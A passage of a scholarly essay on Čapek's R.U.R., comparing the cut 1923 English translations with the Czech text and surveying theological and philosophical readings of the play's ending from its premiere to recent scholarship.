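Little of this was in the text that made the play famous in English. Čejková (2023), in *The upcoming book "R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life"*, calls Selver's 1923 translation probably the most used English one. Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) lists three different English texts dated 1923. Doubleday published one in New York under Selver's name alone, Samuel French published another credited to Selver and Playfair, and Oxford University Press published a British one. Both American texts stop when Alquist names Adam and Eve, while the Oxford text includes a long closing speech.

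The Samuel French edition, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), keeps most of the charge against the inventors. Old Rossum still wants to replace God, and young Rossum still plays at being God. Alquist still complains about old Rossum's "Godless tricks", in a passage that Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) reprints. Nana says less, and the edition omits Alquist's speech about Sodom but keeps his prayer against the robots.

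The last act changes much more:

| Full text | Samuel French text, 1923 |
|---|---|
| The robots say that they became souls and that humans are their fathers | Both claims are missing |
| Alquist says that nothing is more alien to man than his image | Missing |
| Alquist cuts Damon, who returns covered in blood | Radius takes Damon's place, and Alquist comes out saying that he cannot do it |
| Alquist falls asleep lamenting the end of life | Alquist falls asleep after praying that mankind will not perish |
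| Primus says that Gall made him and Helena | Gall is not mentioned as their maker |
| Alquist marries the couple, reads Genesis and recites Simeon's song | Alquist says "Adam—Eve" and the curtain falls |

Alquist's prayer before sleep makes this version more pious in one respect. He asks the Lord not to let mankind perish from the earth, and after a count of ten Primus and Helena walk in hand in hand, as if in answer. The opening of the epilogue also turns Alquist's wish that there should at least be robots into a request to the Lord. Nobody mentions that Gall made the couple, so a spectator has less reason to suspect that they were engineered.

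The English version of 1923 loses the argument about what the robots are. In the Czech, the robots have already said that they gained souls, and the love scene follows from that change. Without their claim, the scene comes as a surprise reversal. Nobody declares manufactured beings good, because the reading from Genesis is gone too. The audience hears that men tried to replace God, sees them die for it, and then gets the names Adam and Eve as a hint of mercy. This is much closer to a plain story of men usurping God's role as creator than the Czech play is.

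The cuts also leave open whether the robots can have children. In the Samuel French text, the robots say, "You made us sterile." In the New York production, however, the critic John Corbin saw the robot Helena holding a robot baby in the final scene, an addition that settled a question Čapek had left open.

### Who made the cuts

Abrash says Selver's version severely distorts the play. Comparing it with Novack-Jones's translation, he counts seventeen of seventy-four pages missing, including more than half of the last act. He finds the loss of Alquist's final speech the most astonishing change. He also lists softened words. "Jesus Christ" becomes "good gracious", and "organism" becomes "mechanism", an important change in a play about living matter. Not all of his examples apply to every edition. The word "sterile", which he says is absent, appears in the Samuel French text.

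Robert Philmus (2001), in *Matters of Translation*, thinks Selver has been blamed too much. Drawing mostly on a typescript in the British Library, he argues that neither of the two published versions he examined, nor the two combined, represents Selver's own work. He regards both as translations by committee. He adds that Selver worked from the first Czech edition or a manuscript, so it is unfair to fault him for departing from the revised edition of 1921. This weakens Abrash's page count as evidence, because Novack-Jones translated the revision. It does not account for the missing ending, since Alquist's long speech is in the last pages of the 1920 edition, which Blackbird reproduces.

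The Theatre Guild, which produced the play in New York, made further changes to Playfair's adaptation in rehearsal. Censorship may also have contributed to the cuts. The Lord Chamberlain's Office, which licensed plays for the British stage, objected to Alquist's quoting the Bible. But the London producers did not submit their typescript until the spring of 1923, after the New York production had opened in October 1922. The objection therefore cannot have caused the American cut, unless Playfair anticipated it and removed the passage himself. In June 1923 Čapek sent the closing lines to Edward Marsh, an English patron of the arts, and described them as "suppressed" in the English version.

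## How the play's theology has been read, 1921 to 2026

### Hradec Králové, Prague and London

Amateurs, many of them railway workers, gave the first performance of *R.U.R.* in Hradec Králové on 2 January 1921, against the orders of the company that held the rights. Odorčák and Bakošová recount that they were fined more than 1,200 crowns for this, about four months' wages for a factory worker. The performance also led to the play's first review, in which an anonymous critic liked its politics but found Alquist's philosophical tirades absurd, and suggested changing the ending so that spectators would pay more attention to the political theme.

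The professional premiere followed in Prague on 25 January. Several reviewers were enthusiastic, but critics on the radical left disliked the ending. Holý (2018), in *Karel Čapek*, quotes two of them. A. M. Píša wrote that Čapek had not answered the question he raised, only covered it with faith and hope. Arnošt Dvořák called the play "brilliant kitsch" and correctly predicted that it would soon make a triumphal tour of Europe's theatres. František Ježek, whom Horáková quotes, was kinder. He thought Čapek the dramatist won in the prologue, the philosopher in the next two acts and the poet in the last.

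Čapek published a comment on the play around the same time. *Драмата на Карел Чапек Р.У.Р. и понятието „робот“* (Bílek, 2025), a Bulgarian article on the play and the idea of the robot, quotes him as saying that a miracle restores man to the world in the last act, but that it is a human miracle. Čapek also lists piety among the things he wanted to put on stage, next to love, work, heroism and compassion. His description of the miracle as human makes it harder to read Alquist's last prayer as Čapek's own view, because Alquist thanks the Lord for something that Čapek credits to humanity. It also implies that Čapek counted the two robot lovers as human.

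In *Russians at Large* (1922), the Nevada State Journal wrote that the inventor "goes into the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale" and that the world then starts over in the manner of Adam and Eve.

In 1923 St Martin's Theatre in London held a public discussion of the play, at which George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton disagreed about what it warned against. Chesterton, who had become a Catholic the year before, saw the robots as products of an industrial system estranged from life. Shaw saw them as prefabricated beings with no originality or initiative. He told the audience that they were all robots, and that anyone who thought the robots were factory workers was very much mistaken. Chesterton later wrote that their disagreement mattered to everyone wondering what to do about "modern mechanical civilization".

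Both men often wrote about religion, but in these accounts of the evening they argue about work and passivity. The censor's objection to Alquist's Bible reading may partly explain this.

### Čapek explains himself

Čapek replied in "The Meaning of R.U.R.", which the *Saturday Review* printed on 21 July 1923. He felt that the debaters had paid too much attention to the robots, and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Seton Hill University's guide). In The MIT Press Reader's extract, he explains the Rossums as two kinds of scientist. Old Rossum acts from "a foolish and obstinate wish to prove God to be unnecessary and absurd". Young Rossum has no metaphysical worries, treats experiment as the road to industrial production, and wants to manufacture things rather than prove anything.

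Čapek's words "foolish" and "obstinate" are harsh, but they don't amount to a charge of blasphemy. They suggest that old Rossum was wrong about what chemistry could show. Čapek also calls the play a "comedy of science", in which the product of the human brain has escaped from human hands. That could happen whether or not the inventor believed in God.

Holý quotes a 1922 newspaper article in which Čapek says that he stands behind all his characters and that everyone in the play is right. He names Domin with his superhuman dream, Fabry with his technical progress, Busman, Alquist, Helena and the robots. Each must suffer tragically for their truth, he says, or it would not be a great one. The list leaves out Nana and both Rossums, though Čapek was probably not trying to be complete. He therefore does not expressly grant a truth to Nana, who calls the robots blasphemous, or to old Rossum, who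 set out to refute God.

Holý warns against reading the article as relativism. He thinks Čapek distrusted any single truth imposed by monologue or force, but still gave some voices more weight than others. Holý ranks Alquist, Helena and Nana above Domin, Fabry and the robot leaders, though he allows that Čapek grants the robots a right to revolt. Alquist's ranking has good support, since Čapek wrote favourably of him in 1923. The case for Nana rests on the plot, in which she is right about the danger, though she is wrong about nearly everything else.

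The Catholic writer Jaroslav Durych thought Čapek was a relativist. According to Odorčák and Bakošová, Durych insisted in 1926 that morality needs categorical principles. He accused Čapek of hypocrisy and ignorance of history, and hinted at a secret plot to play down Christianity's part in making the modern world. Čapek replied that Durych was politicising and militarising religion. They were still quarrelling a decade later, when Durych treated Čapek's support for the Spanish Republic as anti-Catholicism. After Čapek died on 25 December 1938, one obituary called him "enemy number 3" of the Czech nation and its Catholic consciousness. Several Catholic intellectuals have since condemned the campaign against him, and in 2008 Martin C. Putna published a Catholic request for Čapek's forgiveness.

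The quarrel was more about Čapek's whole outlook than about *R.U.R.* But the play could offend someone like Durych, because if Domin and Alquist are both right, the rule against playing God is only one truth among several.

In June 1935, after reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, Čapek protested in a newspaper column, later published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). In it he explains what Rossum had synthesised and refuses "with outright horror" any responsibility for the thought that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He calls life an incomprehensible mystery and says that it will reach fulfilment in the robots only when they acquire souls, which takes "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism". He claims to have invented the robots with "the metaphysical humility of a spiritualist".

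By "spiritualist" he presumably means someone who believes that spirit is real and that matter does not explain everything. The column therefore places him against old Rossum's materialism. A reviewer in The Spectator (1923) had credited Rossum with producing life itself, a claim Čapek had been careful not to make. The column never mentions God, its tone is half joking, and Čapek wrote it fifteen years after the play, so it is better evidence of what he disliked about materialism than of what he believed instead.

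### Pride and punishment

In The MIT Press Reader, the technology analyst John Jordan gives the usurpation reading in its simplest form: *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* both show human hubris in the attempt to create artificial life, and people then "pay the price for aspiring to play God". But in his own summary of the plot, humans were doomed even before the revolt, because mechanisation had overtaken basic human traits and people could no longer reproduce. On that account, the damage comes from what people did with the robots, and creating them would have been harmless by itself.

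Holý compares the play to Goethe's *Faust* and says one can read it, in a certain sense, as a story of creation, fall and salvation. The creation is old Rossum's attempt to depose God. The fall comes when people arm the robots, stop working and stop having children, while Nana and Alquist accuse them of devilish pride. Salvation comes with the robot lovers, whom Alquist takes for a miracle from God. Jerz adds that Damon's name suggests a demon, just as Domin's suggests the Lord, and that both characters dream of using machinery to improve on nature.

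The play does contain the biblical language Holý quotes, and his reading explains more of the play than Jordan's because it accounts for the ending. He is less convincing when he calls the play an apocalypse in the original biblical sense, in which sinners perish and the righteous can hope for new life. Nana dies, and although Alquist survives, the new life goes to two robots he has only just met. Holý also notes that Čapek added the love scenes to an ending he had written earlier, so the salvation may not have been part of the original plan.

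In a 1966 essay, "Modern Myth", which Horáková summarises, the writer Ivan Klíma compared the characters to the allegorical figures of medieval morality plays and the plot to the fateful conflicts of ancient drama. In his view, the people on the island are like demigods, and the robots embody fate, which humans may resist but cannot alter. He asked whether all gods might have come into being this way. On this reading, a divine power punishes hubris through the attack on the factory, but that power is closer to Greek fate than to the God of Genesis.

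Horáková objects that Klíma seems to overlook the prologue, where the robots he treats as gods work as a typist and a servant. Being stronger than people does not make them divine. She thinks the superhuman forces Čapek feared were crowds of decent, slightly thieving, selfish little people, along with monopolies and joint-stock companies. In a secular society such powers can look divine, because they run everybody's life and nobody can reach them. This fits the play well, since Domin and his colleagues cannot stop the factory even when they see the danger, and Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends as well as Rossum's godless tricks.

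Horáková herself reads *R.U.R.* as a satirical comedy built on mistaken identity, one of the oldest comic plots. Helena takes robots for people and then people for robots, and Horáková thinks the later acts only develop this joke. In her reading, the directors are so specialised that they resemble machines, and their rituals are empty. Her best example comes near the end of Act Two, when the besieged humans address a light bulb whose glow means that the power station is still holding out. Fabry calls it the *hromnička* of mankind, Alquist an eternal lamp of God and a holy candle of faith, and Domin a torch that passes from age to age. Helena calls it the evening lamp of the family and tells imaginary children to go to sleep before it goes out.

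Horáková reads this scene as only a hollow ceremony, partly because Čapek arranges the voices almost like an operatic ensemble. But a *hromnička* is a candle blessed at Candlemas, which Czech families traditionally lit during storms and beside the dying, and both uses suit the scene. Candlemas also commemorates the day Simeon held the infant Jesus and spoke the prayer that Alquist recites at the end of the play. Praying to a light bulb is ridiculous, but these characters know they are about to die. Horáková's approach works best for the prologue, and it gives her little to say about the Bible reading.

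In *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, an essay written about half a century after Čapek's death, Klíma still treats hubris as the fault, but its punishment comes through ordinary cause and effect instead of from the gods. Klíma says Čapek doubted that anything threatened mankind more than uncontrolled Faustian desire. In his account, a man who feels equal to the creator thinks he can and should make the world conform to his own idea. He stops noticing how complicated the world is, disturbs some hidden structure and sets off a calamity. Gall does more or less this when he makes the robots irritable and fails to foresee a revolt.

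Klíma supports his case with Čapek's novel *The Factory of the Absolute* (1922), in which everyone believes he has found the true god and must bring him to others, and the disputes grow into wars. Too much belief causes the damage in the novel, so if the same fault destroys the world in both works, it cannot be atheism. It is closer to being so certain of a grand idea that one stops considering the people it affects, as both old Rossum and a crusader can.

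Klíma sums up the contrast in the play by saying that people like Domin lead the world to ruin and people like Alquist warn against following them. This is too simple, because Čapek said that Domin was right too. Klíma partly answers this objection by suggesting that Čapek shared the urge to save the world and used Alquist's words to restrain himself.

### Does the play teach fear of knowledge?

Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories borrowed Čapek's word, disliked stories in which artificial creatures turn on their makers. He called the fear of this a "Frankenstein complex", and according to Odorčák and Bakošová he thought *R.U.R.* had helped to reinforce it around the world. He complained that such stories teach people to fear knowledge, when the sensible response to a dangerous invention is to build it more safely.

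The play gives him some evidence. Nana says that all inventions are against God, Helena burns the only formula, and Alquist throws his scientific books on the floor before he opens the Bible. But burning the formula doesn't help the household. Čapek might also have agreed with part of the complaint, since he too objected to stories about murderous machines. Odorčák and Bakošová add that the first English translation may have contributed to the play's grim reputation, because its omissions simplified the drama.

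### Faith and hope as an evasion

Píša's complaint that Čapek had used faith and hope to cover his problem has persisted. Odorčák and Bakošová cite James Naughton and Yvonne Howell, both writing in 1984, and Patrick Parrinder in 2015 as scholars who dismissed Čapek's conclusions as naive, vague or open. The complaint is fair in one respect, since Alquist has no evidence that the couple can have children when he announces that life will not perish.

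Odorčák and Bakošová consider a more cynical explanation for the hopeful ending, that Čapek needed to send people home happy after they had sat through the vivisection of a robot. The Prague production showed that scene only in silhouette behind glass, but a spectator still fainted once. They reply that Čapek had written about selflessness in 1912, returned to it in his essay on Bergson a few months before the play and kept writing about it afterwards. Holý finds similar hope at the end of *The Factory of the Absolute* and *Krakatit* (1924). It is absent from Čapek's later works about catastrophe, *War with the Newts* (1936) and *The White Plague* (1937), which Holý thinks strike people today as more powerful.

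This shows that Čapek meant the ending sincerely, but not that the play justifies it. He had doubts about the play himself. In a letter written before the Prague premiere, which Horáková quotes, he says that *R.U.R.* is too much of a polemic and that discovering a piece of real poetry in the world is better than protesting.

### Salvation through altruism

Odorčák and Bakošová try to show that the ending makes sense as philosophy. They start by asking why Alquist stops despairing, even though he is going to die, his species is finished, and the robots will probably die out too.

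Odorčák and Bakošová begin with Čapek's account of how the idea for the play came to him on a crowded suburban tram, where workers on their way to the factories stood patiently even on the steps. Each passenger had a good reason to travel, and the tram ran because of all those reasons together. Odorčák and Bakošová connect this with Čapek's belief that there are many truths, which can add up to the truth of a whole system. If a system can have its own truth, they reason, so can a technology. They conclude that Čapek thought of robots as ordinary fellow passengers, neither gods nor puppets, and that his pragmatism let him treat robots and humans as equals.

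Odorčák and Bakošová next take Čapek's answer to Bergson, that selflessness reaches beyond a person's own death, and apply it to robots as well as humans. On their reading, Alquist considers such selfless love the essence of humanity. When he sees it in two robots, he has something in common with them and can believe that human history was not in vain.

Odorčák and Bakošová then offer two explanations of how this saves anyone, the first of which is transhumanist. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, often to benefit the person who is enhanced, but that would not help Alquist. So Odorčák and Bakošová turn to what they call protective transhumanism, the idea of changing our species into one that can survive threats we cannot. They read the play as an accidental moral enhancement, in which Gall alters the robots' biology and some of them become capable of empathy and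 altruism. If altruism is the essential human property, humanity does not go entirely extinct, because its artificial offspring preserve what matters.

The second version is posthumanist, which means it rejects the idea that humans stand above other beings. Some posthumanists want to reform the laws and institutions that put humans first, but by Act Three Alquist has no society left to reform. Others make the metaphysical claim that no species is exceptional and each is a temporary part of the flux of life. In this version, Alquist finds peace because he accepts that human qualities were never special. The robots' love reminds him that being human was a great thing while it lasted.

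In the first version, altruism is the human essence, which the robots inherit, while in the second, posthumanist version it was never exclusively human. The play gives more support to the first, since the robots call humans their fathers and say that the voice in them is human. Čapek's remark that the miracle is a human one also supports it. The posthumanist version's idea of a temporary part in the flux of life is also a problem, because it is very close to the view of individuals that Čapek rejected in Bergson.

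The transhumanist version also has trouble accounting for individuals. A quality can survive the deaths of everyone who had it, but that offers little salvation to Alquist, who keeps calling out to his dead friends. Odorčák and Bakošová describe him as a fervent believer in technology, which is odd because he has just poured the test tubes out on the floor, and he thanks God and love, not Gall.

Odorčák and Bakošová acknowledge several other weaknesses. Altruism, they admit, may be less effective or less essential than Alquist and Čapek suppose, and the transhumanist version may rest on a confused idea of what a species is. They also concede that Čapek explained the play's meaning only in human-centred terms, and that it is equally valid to read it as a dark play about violence and extinction. They leave open whether either kind of salvation works, and they say that Čapek was a humanist,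 not a transhumanist or posthumanist.

One piece of their evidence is doubtful, as they point out in a note. They quote Čapek as saying that even an extreme pessimist would see the "divine significance" of the extinct human species and call it a great thing to be human. Other writers trace the quotation to the *Saturday Review* article, but the Czech version does not contain it. Hallemeier does say in Act Two that it was a great thing to be human, and in 1921 Čapek called man infinitely valuable and great. The doubt therefore mainly affects the word "divine", which is important to a theological reading.

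### What the robots gain

Odorčák and Bakošová count Kamila Kinyon's 1999 article "The Phenomenology of Robots" among the few studies that take Čapek's relationship with belief seriously. Kinyon examines the robots' confrontations with death. Čapek held, contrary to Bergson, that death helps to make a creature an individual. If so, a robot that can dread its own end, as Damon does on the dissecting table, is already more than a product. But the robots must gain more than a fear of death, since Alquist blesses the two who are ready to die for each other.

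In his 2025 article, Bílek explains the soul as consciousness and individuality. This is a reasonable translation for a modern reader, and it fits his view that the play's central problem is man and his humanity. But it also makes the robots' change sound like something a psychologist could test for, whereas Čapek himself said the change took some mysticism.
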